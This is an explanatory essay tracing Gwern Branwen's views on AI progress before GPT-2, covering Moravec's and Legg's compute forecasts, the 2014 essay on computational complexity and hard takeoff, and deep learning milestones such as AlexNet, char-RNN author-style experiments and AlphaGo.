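# Gwern Branwen's views on AI progress before GPT-2

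## Early forecasts based on computing power, and why Gwern doubted them

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist and researcher who began by editing Wikipedia and now publishes long essays on a personal website. Gwern became known in AI circles for *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, a text-generating program that the company OpenAI had just announced. Gwern argues in it that intelligence comes from simple learning units given enough data and computing power, so AI systems will keep improving as their builders make them larger. Few researchers accepted this at the time. Gwern also credits forecasts that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made decades earlier.

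Gwern once thought those forecasts absurd, and people are interested in these early views because Gwern later came to a different one. Most of the evidence about them is recollection, mainly from an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Gwern has republished as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. A few surviving documents from around 2009 to 2012 provide a check on the recollections.

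A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. A training procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs improve. Deep learning means doing this with networks of many layers. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from many simple units that learn, without hand-written rules. Most commercial AI in the 1980s instead used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists.

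Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. A compute forecast predicts when AGI will arrive by estimating how much calculation the human brain does and when a computer that does as much will be affordable. The second estimate usually relies on Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years, which has made calculation steadily cheaper.

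### Moravec's calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Engineers understood the function of this part of the brain fairly well, and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec used the comparison to get a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Moravec took the retina to process about ten such million-point images per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

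100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

That is 10^14 instructions per second, or only about 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but his figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand or so neurons do together.

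Moravec offered two cross-checks of his brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured the fraction independently. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which would put the brain at about 100 million MIPS, in line with his estimate.

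The step from retina to brain is the least certain. Moravec scaled by size, but scaling by the paper's neuron counts (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) multiplies by only 1,000 and gives an answer a hundred times smaller. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recounts an earlier estimate that did use neuron counts. It arrived at 10 trillion operations per second, which would be available in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

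Errors of this size matter less than one might expect, because the forecast assumes that computing power per dollar grows exponentially. If it doubles every 12 to 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the date by seven to ten years.

To set a date, Moravec asked when a machine with brain-like power would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of that power in 1998, but he doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price would take about 27 doublings, ending around 2017 if computing power doubled every year and around 2030 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec's answer was the 2020s, with the necessary power in home computers "before 2030".

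Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly insect level on his scale, because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. When the available power began to double yearly after 1990, long-stalled projects in reading text and recognising speech started to work. Character-reading programs relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS some learned unusual typefaces from examples.

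The paper says a little about where better software comes from. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s, but he did not predict that human-level machines would arrive as soon as it went on sale. He allowed about half a century for the hardest human skills, such as movement and social interaction.

### Kurzweil's and Legg's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this line of thought to a much larger public under the name of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses the human mind and technological change accelerates until it can't be predicted. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) summarises the argument as a claim that a few decades of progress in chips and software, with Moore's law as the key, would produce computers that first equal human reasoning and then far exceed it. Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass as human in conversation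 by 2029.

Kurzweil mostly added breadth to Moravec's argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sceptic, complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw Moore's-law curves everywhere, including in economic output, mobile phones and the resolution of brain imaging. Brain imaging matters most here because Kurzweil hoped engineers could learn the brain's methods by scanning it, which was at least a proposal for how to get the software.

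Gwern followed the forecasts of Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, most closely. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds and predicted machines capable of about 10^18 FLOPS (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second) by 2020. For a decade, he had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He now gave a probability distribution in which 2025 was the most likely year, 2028 was the mean, and there was a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman commented on the post that 90% was far too confident when other well-informed people disagreed.

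On 31 December 2011 Legg left the distribution unchanged and added a nearer milestone. He predicted that by the end of 2019 there would be an impressive "proto-AGI". This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Gwern's 2024 paraphrase runs a little differently. In that version Legg predicted a first generalist system around 2019, the first human-like agents with general abilities around 2025, and AGI by 2030. The 2019 date agrees with the 2011 post. The other two have drifted. Legg's 2025 was the likeliest year for human-level AGI itself, and the average was 2028, so Gwern's version moves the goal back by a few years and puts an intermediate stage where Legg had put the goal. Gwern also remembers the predictions as "very precise", whereas Legg's 90% range was eighteen years wide.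 None of this is surprising in a spoken recollection thirteen years on, but anyone scoring Legg's forecasts should use the posts. (Legg has kept to the date: The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports even odds for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.)

A larger mismatch is that Gwern groups Legg with Moravec and Kurzweil as people who expected better hardware to lead to the right algorithms, while Legg's 2009 post concludes that computing power is "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question is whether researchers can find those algorithms. Legg expected neuroscience to supply hints. He also expected learning methods then under development, including an early kind of deep neural network, to fill the role of the brain's cortex within about ten years. He thought compute still mattered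 because it helped researchers search for algorithms and let them use inefficient ones.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and was, by the 2024 account, "super skeptical", mainly about software. Even if a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer arrived on schedule, it would still need a program, and nobody could work out that program from the price of chips. Gwern found it "ludicrous" to suppose that a big enough supercomputer would "summon out of nonexistence the correct algorithm", and called the idea a "build it and they will come" view of progress. Algorithms seemed to be hard mathematics that demanded deep insight. If so, a forecaster could learn very little about AGI by extrapolating transistor counts, because they don't measure progress on algorithms.

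Moravec started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that detect edges, so he could count the instructions. Nobody had written a program for the rest of the brain. He multiplied the retina figure by 100,000 to estimate the computing power that software for the whole brain would need, assuming it would be about as efficient as edge detection. The calculation doesn't estimate how long that software would take to write.

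In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a retrospective draft for a 2019 newsletter, Gwern grants that the brain proves such an algorithm exists. But in response to the argument that neural networks resemble brains, Gwern points out that most connectionist work was a caricature of real neurobiology, and that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Somebody could accept that brains are physical machines and still have no reason to bet on neural networks in particular. To such a person, talk of "brain-equivalent computing power" arriving in 2010 or 2030 sounded "more like wishful thinking than good science".

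The two sides disagreed fundamentally about how people find algorithms. If people find them mostly by trying things and keeping what works, cheaper compute allows more attempts, and Legg's remark about hunting for algorithms is enough to defend the forecast. Gwern assumed instead that discovery depends on rare mathematical insight, so more attempts would hardly help. By 2024 he was calling that assumption the basic error.

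Reading about the history of AI did not raise Gwern's expectations, because excellent engineers with purpose-built computers had produced very little intelligence. Around 2009 Gwern read old journals and news stories to improve Wikipedia's article on Lisp machines, specialised 1980s computers that ran Lisp, then AI researchers' favourite programming language. In a draft, Gwern describes being amazed by the machines' operating systems and software, which seemed far better than the Linux of 2009, but doing "a lot of eye-rolling" at the expert systems and robots that passed for AI at the time.

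That could plausibly feed a doubt about hardware, although Gwern does not draw the connection explicitly. The episode fits Moravec's story equally well, because AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS in those years. Expert systems also depended more than any other approach on human insight, which people wrote in rule by rule, so their failure did little to support the view that insight matters more than compute.

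### What Gwern wrote at the time

Gwern was reading Legg in these years. In a comment on Legg's December 2009 post, Gwern quoted the prediction of 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and noted that it now had an entry on PredictionBook, a website where people record forecasts so that they can score them later. This hardware forecast was the part of the post that anyone could check against a published list of supercomputers. Gwern didn't mention the AGI dates in the comment.

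The fullest early document is *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that dates from 2012. Gwern has revised it since (it mentions a power cut at a chip factory in June 2019), so parts of today's version may have been added later. Gwern concludes that governments could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories, which are very expensive and belong to a handful of companies, but declines to argue for doing so.

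The reasoning depends on a distinction between two routes to machine intelligence: whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it in a computer, and AGI that researchers design from scratch. Emulation is supposed to be fairly straightforward engineering that needs an enormous amount of hardware. The estimates Gwern cites range from 10^18 FLOPS, which a supercomputer might reach by 2019, to 10^43, which would take until 2111. Even the lowest is about ten thousand times Moravec's figure, because an emulation has to copy the brain's machinery, while Moravec was estimating the compute needed to match only its results. AGI from scratch might need as much compute as an emulation, or much less if efficient algorithms exist. Gwern writes that faster hardware therefore makes emulation more likely to come first, while AGI from scratch benefits from "powerful software/algorithms/mathematical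 insight".

Gwern described the same position to Patel twelve years later, including the mathematics, which is the best evidence that he remembered it accurately. Under these assumptions, a government that held back chip production would favour designed AGI by delaying the rival approach. The same policy would delay designed AGI too on the view Gwern held by 2020.

The essay gives a second reason for caution about compute forecasts, which Gwern does not mention in the interview. Gwern thought the Moore's law trend could break, whereas Moravec had treated warnings about its end as a recurring false alarm. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity, and the price of storage, which had been halving every year, jumped. Gwern then made four dated predictions that assumed the yearly halving would resume from the new, higher price. All four proved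 too optimistic. On that assumption, a dollar should have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33.

Those forecasts include dates and numbers, but neither the comment on Legg's post nor *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a year by which Gwern expected AGI or a probability that it would ever come. Gwern's later talk of a shrinking timeline therefore has no starting figure.

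## The 2014 essay "Complexity no Bar to AI"

Gwern's doubt about compute forecasts was whether anybody could write the software for AGI. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern instead considers how much a smarter-than-human AI could do once somebody had built it. Some critics thought it could do little more than people can, because many important problems get so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Gwern wrote the essay in 2014 and has revised it several times since.

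### Naam's and Myhrvold's arguments

By February 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam had written two guest posts on the subject for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. The novelist William Hertling replied that month in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling 2014). He praised both posts, offered "a slight rebuttal", and compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where nobody knows the probabilities well enough to settle it.

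Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter successor, which designs a smarter one still, with each step faster than the last. Naam objects that the difficulty of interesting problems usually grows faster than their size. In computational chemistry, even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², the square of the system's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work. In the original post, Naam supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem and concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

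The 70% comes from a square root. Set the team's intelligence at 1 and the AI's at 2, so that the AI can put in twice the design effort. If effort rises with the square of the intelligence designed, twice the effort buys √2 times the intelligence, or about 1.41. Compared with the AI's own 2, that is:

√2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

This can't be right, because the team had already built an AI of intelligence 2. Twice the team's effort should therefore produce 2 × √2, or about 2.83, which is a gain. Naam's updated post corrects the figure. The successor is now 40% more intelligent than the AI that designed it, the next one gains 19%, and the gains go on shrinking. Each multiplier is the square root of the one before, so together they approach a limit:

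2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

The AI's intelligence at most doubles, and Naam still concludes "Not a takeoff". The second guest post added graphs by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which growth leveled off in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than linearly.

Gwern also quotes a looser argument from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so "at least for now" the people who work on them "need never fear for lack of work". He thought intelligence was similar, a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, many of which can't be automated.

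### Gwern's reconstruction

Computational complexity is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Sorting a list is easy, since the number of steps grows only a little faster than the list. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is much harder. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion. Good algorithms avoid checking every trip, but no known algorithm stays fast on every large set of cities.

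NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem, such as the travelling salesman problem, is at least as hard as anything in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of one quickly. NP-hardness results usually apply to finding an exact answer in the worst case, which is the hardest input of a given size.

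To see why this might hold back an AI, take a problem where each extra item doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Neither Naam nor Myhrvold spelled out how such facts limit an AI's effect on the world, so Gwern fills in the steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult classes, such as NP-hard.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
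3. The best agent therefore solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

"Complexity no Bar to AI" responds to the argument that a superhuman AI would change little, and that all AIs together would therefore change little too. Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid but disputes its assumptions.

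### Hard problems with good enough answers

Most real tasks don't demand an exact answer to the worst case. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour for travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. Closing that gap might take an enormous amount of computing, but a delivery company doesn't need to. Gwern doesn't address Naam's warning that an approximate answer may be wrong, which could matter a good deal to an AI redesigning itself.

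People can also change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car that sees worse than a human driver can carry laser sensors. Naam gave protein folding as one example of a problem that stayed hard despite trillions of times more computing power per dollar. Gwern's page now points to AlphaFold 2, a 2020 DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes by learning from known ones instead of fully simulating the physics.

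### Faster hardware, and more of it

Complexity classes exclude constant factors by design, such as chip speed and program efficiency, so one agent can solve the same N² problem a thousand times faster than another. Gwern points out that specialised chips and careful programming can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can get more computers.

How much this helps depends on the problem. A thousandfold speed-up lets an agent solve an N² problem about 32 times as large, which is a substantial advantage. If each added item doubles the work, the same speed-up allows only about ten more items. Gwern's reply is therefore strong against Naam's N² example but weak against the exponential difficulty that Naam also thought likely, where Gwern has to rely on approximation and on changing the problem.

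A recent result shows that an algorithm can have lower complexity but be almost no faster in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-discovered algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, down from n log n. For a billion data points that saves less than one part in a trillion, even before counting constant factors, and Aaronson doesn't expect anybody to deploy it soon.

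Gwern makes two objections to Naam's arithmetic. The first is that an AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself, so a successor only 70% as intelligent makes no sense. That is true, but it applies only to the figure that Naam later corrected, which Gwern's page still quotes. The second is that Naam's model holds resources fixed, which is also true of the corrected version. Naam acknowledges that the graphs leave out new hardware from outside, although they do count hardware that the AI designs for itself.

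Suppose, in the corrected model, that hardware doubles with each generation and that design effort is intelligence times hardware. The AI of intelligence 2 then has four times the original team's effort, which is enough to double the intelligence, so its successor has intelligence 4 and the next has 8. This removes the ceiling, but intelligence grows only as fast as the supply of hardware.

### Small advantages, many moves and many copies

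Gwern also argues that small improvements can bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a lot by cutting another 1 or 2% of waste from its routes. Both examples involve competition, where a competitor with a narrow lead can win the whole prize. They are less relevant where nobody is competing, and Gwern doesn't estimate how much of what an AI might do would be competitive.

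Small advantages also accumulate, and chess gives Gwern a worked example. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, while Komodo, probably the best chess program in 2016, was rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358) ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.94

If Komodo wins 94% of its games against Carlsen and loses the rest, it wins a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.

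The calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning, but the score also counts a draw as half a point. A score of 0.94 could mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses, in which case Carlsen could not win a match. Ignoring draws therefore doesn't weaken Gwern's point. A bigger problem is that the two ratings aren't on quite the same scale, because programs mostly earn theirs against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people.

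The essay's last reply is that whole brain emulations would be no better than people at any NP-hard problem, but anyone with enough hardware could run millions of them. Gwern finds it hard to believe that this would leave society much as it was. I.J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, did not require unlimited growth. On Gwern's reading, they needed only for improvement to stop well above human level.

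### The passage on neuron counts

The essay comes closest to a scaling argument in a passage about animals. Gwern lists neuron counts of 250,000 for a fly, 71 million for a mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. The mouse has 284 times as many neurons as the fly but is hardly 284 times as clever, and the cat has about 11 times as many as the mouse but is not very good at catching mice. Each added neuron seems to have increased intelligence by less than the one before. Humans nevertheless went to the moon and drove other species extinct, so greater intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns.

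That is a good answer to Naam, but much weaker evidence that artificial neural networks will improve as they grow. The animals differ in body size, senses and brain structure as well as in neuron count, and Gwern has no agreed measure of intelligence to compare with the neuron counts. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times the human figure, which Gwern attributes to their huge bodies. The passage also doesn't cover training data or training methods, which anyone building a network must choose. A scaling argument would need results from networks of different sizes, trained in a similar way and tested on the same task.

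The essay also contains a parable in which two worms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether a creature with a much larger brain is possible. The sceptical worm mocks "blind faith in progress and lines on graphs" and complains that the other is vague about how so many neurons would organise themselves by learning. Gwern had made similar criticisms of Moravec and Kurzweil, but here he ridicules the sceptic who makes them. He doesn't say when he added the parable, so it may not reflect his views in 2014.

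### Critics

A complexity theorist who replied on Reddit in 2016 accepted that constant factors and average cases matter, but said many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, such as predicting a chaotic system or working out who wins from a random Go position. The theorist also granted that an AI could beat every human at Go without solving the game, since humans can't solve it either. But the theorist objected to imagining a superintelligence as all-powerful, when it might, for instance, fail to break a good cipher. Gwern answered that spies rarely bother to break the cipher when they can hack the computer where someone typed the message.

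Gwern and the theorist disagreed less than their argument suggested. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". They differed more over self-improvement. The theorist thought that if people needed 50 years to build an AGI, the AGI might need another 100 to double the quality of its own design. Gwern's essay does not rule this out.

One reader on the forum LessWrong summarised the essay as showing that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about whether an AI could solve it. Others objected that the class is a decent rule of thumb, since sorting is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The reader withdrew the stronger claim. Gwern's statement that complexity classes "offer little guidance" is milder, but the same objection applies to it. Another commenter pointed out that Gwern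 mistakenly uses quantum computers to illustrate constant factors. Their constant factors are terrible, and their advantage lies in how the work grows with the size of the problem.

Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Complexity No Bar to AI* raised two more problems. One was that calling an NP-hard problem easy "on average" means little until somebody specifies which inputs are typical. The other was that an AI that needs data from physical experiments has to wait for them, however fast it computes.

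In 2025 the investment firm Pebblebed published a broader defence of complexity theory, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas hardness has an exact definition and limits every possible program. It proposes that people use hard problems as barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them against attackers. Cryptography works because the owner of a key has a shortcut that an attacker lacks. Most hard problems give people no such shortcut, so they obstruct humans at least as much as AIs. Gwern quotes an older remark by Scott Aaronson to this effect, that robots would only need better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity.

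### What the essay leaves open

Even if all of Gwern's replies succeed, they remove only one reason to expect slow progress. Whether AI would improve itself quickly depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, how long each round takes and how much hardware is available. Gwern says that properly establishing a limit on AI would require a detailed analysis of this kind, and doesn't attempt one.

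Later writers have found the question difficult. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds mathematically that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It also describes a possibility between Naam's levelling-off and a runaway to infinity, in which growth is faster than exponential but stays finite.

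Gwern replied to Myhrvold that chess and Go are computationally hard too, and computers had already beaten people at both. Computers had similar success in mathematics in 2026, which tested Myhrvold's argument directly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

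In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, less than 10% of them. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. No program can decide every mathematical statement, so Myhrvold was right that some mathematics is beyond any computer. But mathematicians work on particular statements, and this limit doesn't imply that those are beyond a computer.

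Some of the new results strengthen the case for hardness. The list in Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes work on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, finding a better approximation than known methods give is NP-hard. Approximation, one of Gwern's best replies, therefore has limits too, although these are again worst-case limits.

The 2014 essay is not a forecast of 2026, and parts of it were written after 2014. Besides AlphaFold 2 and the 2016 chess program, the page now cites DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which appeared between 2015 and 2017. The passage from Myhrvold must also be a later addition, because it mentions superhuman Go programs, which didn't exist in 2014. The replies to Naam are the part most likely to be original, since they respond to posts from 2014.

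Gwern also says little in the essay about when AGI would arrive or how anyone would build it. Gwern discusses brain emulation as one possibility, and mentions training deep neural networks only as an example of a computationally hard task. Naam had given another reason for doubt, that "No one's really sure how to do it". Gwern doesn't answer this in the essay, though it was close to Gwern's own objection to the compute forecasts. By the 2016 exchange on Reddit, Gwern sounded more hopeful. When the complexity theorist suggested that AGI might take centuries, Gwern replied that building one "has been going well" for a field only about 60 years old.

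## What AlexNet, text-generating networks and AlphaGo changed, 2012–2017

When Gwern wrote in 2016 that the field was going well, the progress was mostly in deep learning. Few AI researchers had worked on it until DanNet and AlexNet, two image-recognition programs, won major contests in 2011 and 2012. Gwern came round to it slowly over the next few years. Newsletters from the later part of the period provide a check on Gwern's recollections.

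### DanNet and AlexNet

Both programs were convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN applies the same small learned detectors to every part of an image, so once it can detect a wheel in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Both ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA built DanNet, which recognised about 99.5% of the traffic signs in a 2011 contest, compared with about 98.8% for people.

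AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, which took two GPUs just under a week. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

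Little of the mathematics was new. CNNs and the method of training them dated from the 1980s, and the biggest changes were in the amount of data and computing power. This was a problem for anyone who thought AI needed a deep insight to progress. Gwern Branwen told Patel in 2024 that the results were impressive, but that either they were "just an isolated success story" or Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right. His caution was reasonable, because success in vision was weak evidence that the same methods could do the other things a brain does.

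### Bigger networks and more uses

By this account, no single result settled the matter. Gwern kept reading papers and noticed that datasets and networks kept growing, and that researchers went from one cheap GPU to two, then eight. (This chronology is approximate, since AlexNet already used two GPUs.) CNNs at first had a few narrow uses, but later someone seemed to apply them to something new every day.

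In the 2019 draft, Gwern adds that deep learning was strongest at perception, where AI had always been weakest, and that networks kept improving as they grew. At the time, networks had millions of connections, and people were already talking about a billion. Gwern saw GPUs as the reverse of the Lisp machines because they were "a nightmare to program for" but produced AI that was "uncannily good".

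In *2015 News*, a newsletter reviewing that year, Gwern called the pace of progress "dizzying" and expected it to be a "new normal". Results were arriving so fast that other people's lists of the year's breakthroughs left out residual networks, a design with shortcuts between layers that made it possible to train networks hundreds of layers deep. Gwern did not mention Moravec or computing power in that review.

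A year later, in *2016 News*, Gwern came closer to a scaling argument, noting that artificial networks don't decay as brain cells do and that no skull or food supply limits their size. Different tasks also have a lot in common, so a network that learns one needs less data for the next. Gwern therefore saw "inherent pressure towards large growing multi-task NNs" and expected more of them as GPU memory increased. But in *2017 News* Gwern wrote that very large networks were missing from that year's work, perhaps because researchers outside Google lacked the hardware. Neither review estimates how much a network improves when it doubles in size, which a forecast would need.

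### Teaching a network to imitate authors

Gwern was also training networks at home. In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a PhD student at Stanford, published a blog post about networks that write text and a program called char-rnn. Goodwin was "somewhat underwhelmed" at first, because much of the sample text seemed no better than the output of a Markov chain, a table of how often each character follows a given string of characters (Goodwin 2016). Commenters on LessWrong made the same comparison in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo*. One pointed out that a Markov chain could also produce readable computer code, but that only the network learned to match brackets and indent lines over long distances.

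A char-RNN reads text one character at a time. At each step it combines the new character with a set of numbers that serves as its memory, predicts the next character, and passes the updated memory to the next step. Training compares each prediction with the actual next character, so nobody has to label the text. It then adjusts the network's connections, working backwards through earlier steps so that the memory improves too.

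A char-RNN trained on both Shakespeare and the Bible tends to write something in between. Gwern's remedy, described in *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, was to put the author's name and a vertical bar at the start of every line of training text. If the name helped to predict the words after it, the network should learn to use it. A user could then get Biblical prose by prompting the network with "BIBLE|".

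The first attempt trained a network with two layers of 747 units each on about 46 million characters of text by seven authors. After 22 hours of training, the network wrote passable English, but its imitation of Shakespeare sounded like a Victorian novel. Gwern suspected that the network was too small to learn both English and the differences between authors. A version with 2,600 units per layer ran out of memory by the next day. Gwern then tried 38 authors. Training kept breaking down, and the network picked up distinctive vocabulary only from the two authors with the most text, Robert Jordan and Mark Twain.

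Gwern finally succeeded by limiting each author to a megabyte of text and switching to torch-rnn, a more memory-efficient program. The network had two layers of 2,500 units and took a week or two to train on a GPU. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.03, compared with 1.08 for a network trained without names. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 36% and 34% for the correct next character.

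The gain was small but enough to change the style. Gwern generated 80,000 characters and judged the 13 passages in them. Eight clearly matched the named author, four matched partly and one failed. (Gwern's own total counts five partial matches, which would make 14 passages.) One partial match, a passage in the style of the science fiction writer R. A. Lafferty, mentioned Renfield, a character from *Dracula*. Gwern could see the names while judging, so a reader who couldn't might have been less generous. Ten of the 31 authors' files also turned out to contain anti-robot tests from the Project Gutenberg website instead of books.

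Several variations failed:

- With the name at both ends of each line, the network stopped learning to use the name at the start. Gwern did not know why.
- With the name only at the end, the network was supposed to learn to identify authors. After weeks of training it still couldn't.
- Gwern trained a network on capitalised, lower-case and ordinary versions of the texts but held back two combinations of author and case. The network could not produce the missing ones.
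- In late 2016 Gwern tried to imitate pages from Geocities, an old web-hosting service. The output kept collapsing into garbage, and then the laptop died.

Gwern concluded that the network should be big enough, that the authors' shares of the text should be balanced, and that training should continue until the network stops improving, because differences between authors appear last. The advice about size fits a belief in scaling, but the experiment can't show that size made the difference, because the successful run also had more authors, balanced data and new software.

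The page gives 2015 as the date of the experiment, but the file for the successful network is dated 27 March 2016. Gwern later added that GPT-2 had shown, "to those with eyes to see", that the approach would work for nearly everything. That remark dates from 2019 at the earliest, so it doesn't show what he expected in 2016. Even in the 2019 draft, he dismisses the idea that anybody could have run a 2016-style char-RNN on a million GPUs and got an AGI. He had come to think only that networks like these had a real chance of reaching human level with further design changes and in combination with reinforcement learning.

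### AlphaGo

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error with rewards, and its most famous success came in the board game Go. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced DeepMind's program of that name on 27 January 2016. The program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) calls the world's best player, 4–1.

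Go is harder for computers than chess because a player has many more moves to choose from and nobody had found a good formula for judging a position. AlphaGo combined three parts, which the LessWrong commenters described from DeepMind's paper:

1. A policy network suggests likely moves. DeepMind trained it for three weeks to predict human moves, using 29 million positions from 160,000 games. It then improved for a day by playing about a million games against itself.
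2. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind spent another week training it on self-play games.
3. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead through possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, and the value network judges positions without playing every game to the end.

Go programs had used this kind of tree search for a decade. Scientific American found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms, only established methods in excellent software. One LessWrong commenter thought AlphaGo was a significant step if AGI would come from large, fast neural networks, but probably a small one if AGI needed a "master algorithm". Gwern had once disagreed with Moravec over much the same question. AlphaGo was evidence against the view that progress requires new mathematics,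 at least in a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice.

Gwern first listed the AlphaGo paper without comment, in *January 2016 News* (2016). After the Lee match, *March 2016 News* (2016) linked to a discussion of AlphaGo as an example of AI risk, with the note "Inside View beat Outside View 4–1". An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, such as the slow improvement of earlier Go programs, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself, here AlphaGo's methods. In the review of 2016, Gwern wrote that AlphaGo's rise from low professional to world-champion level showed "the potential for rapid advance".

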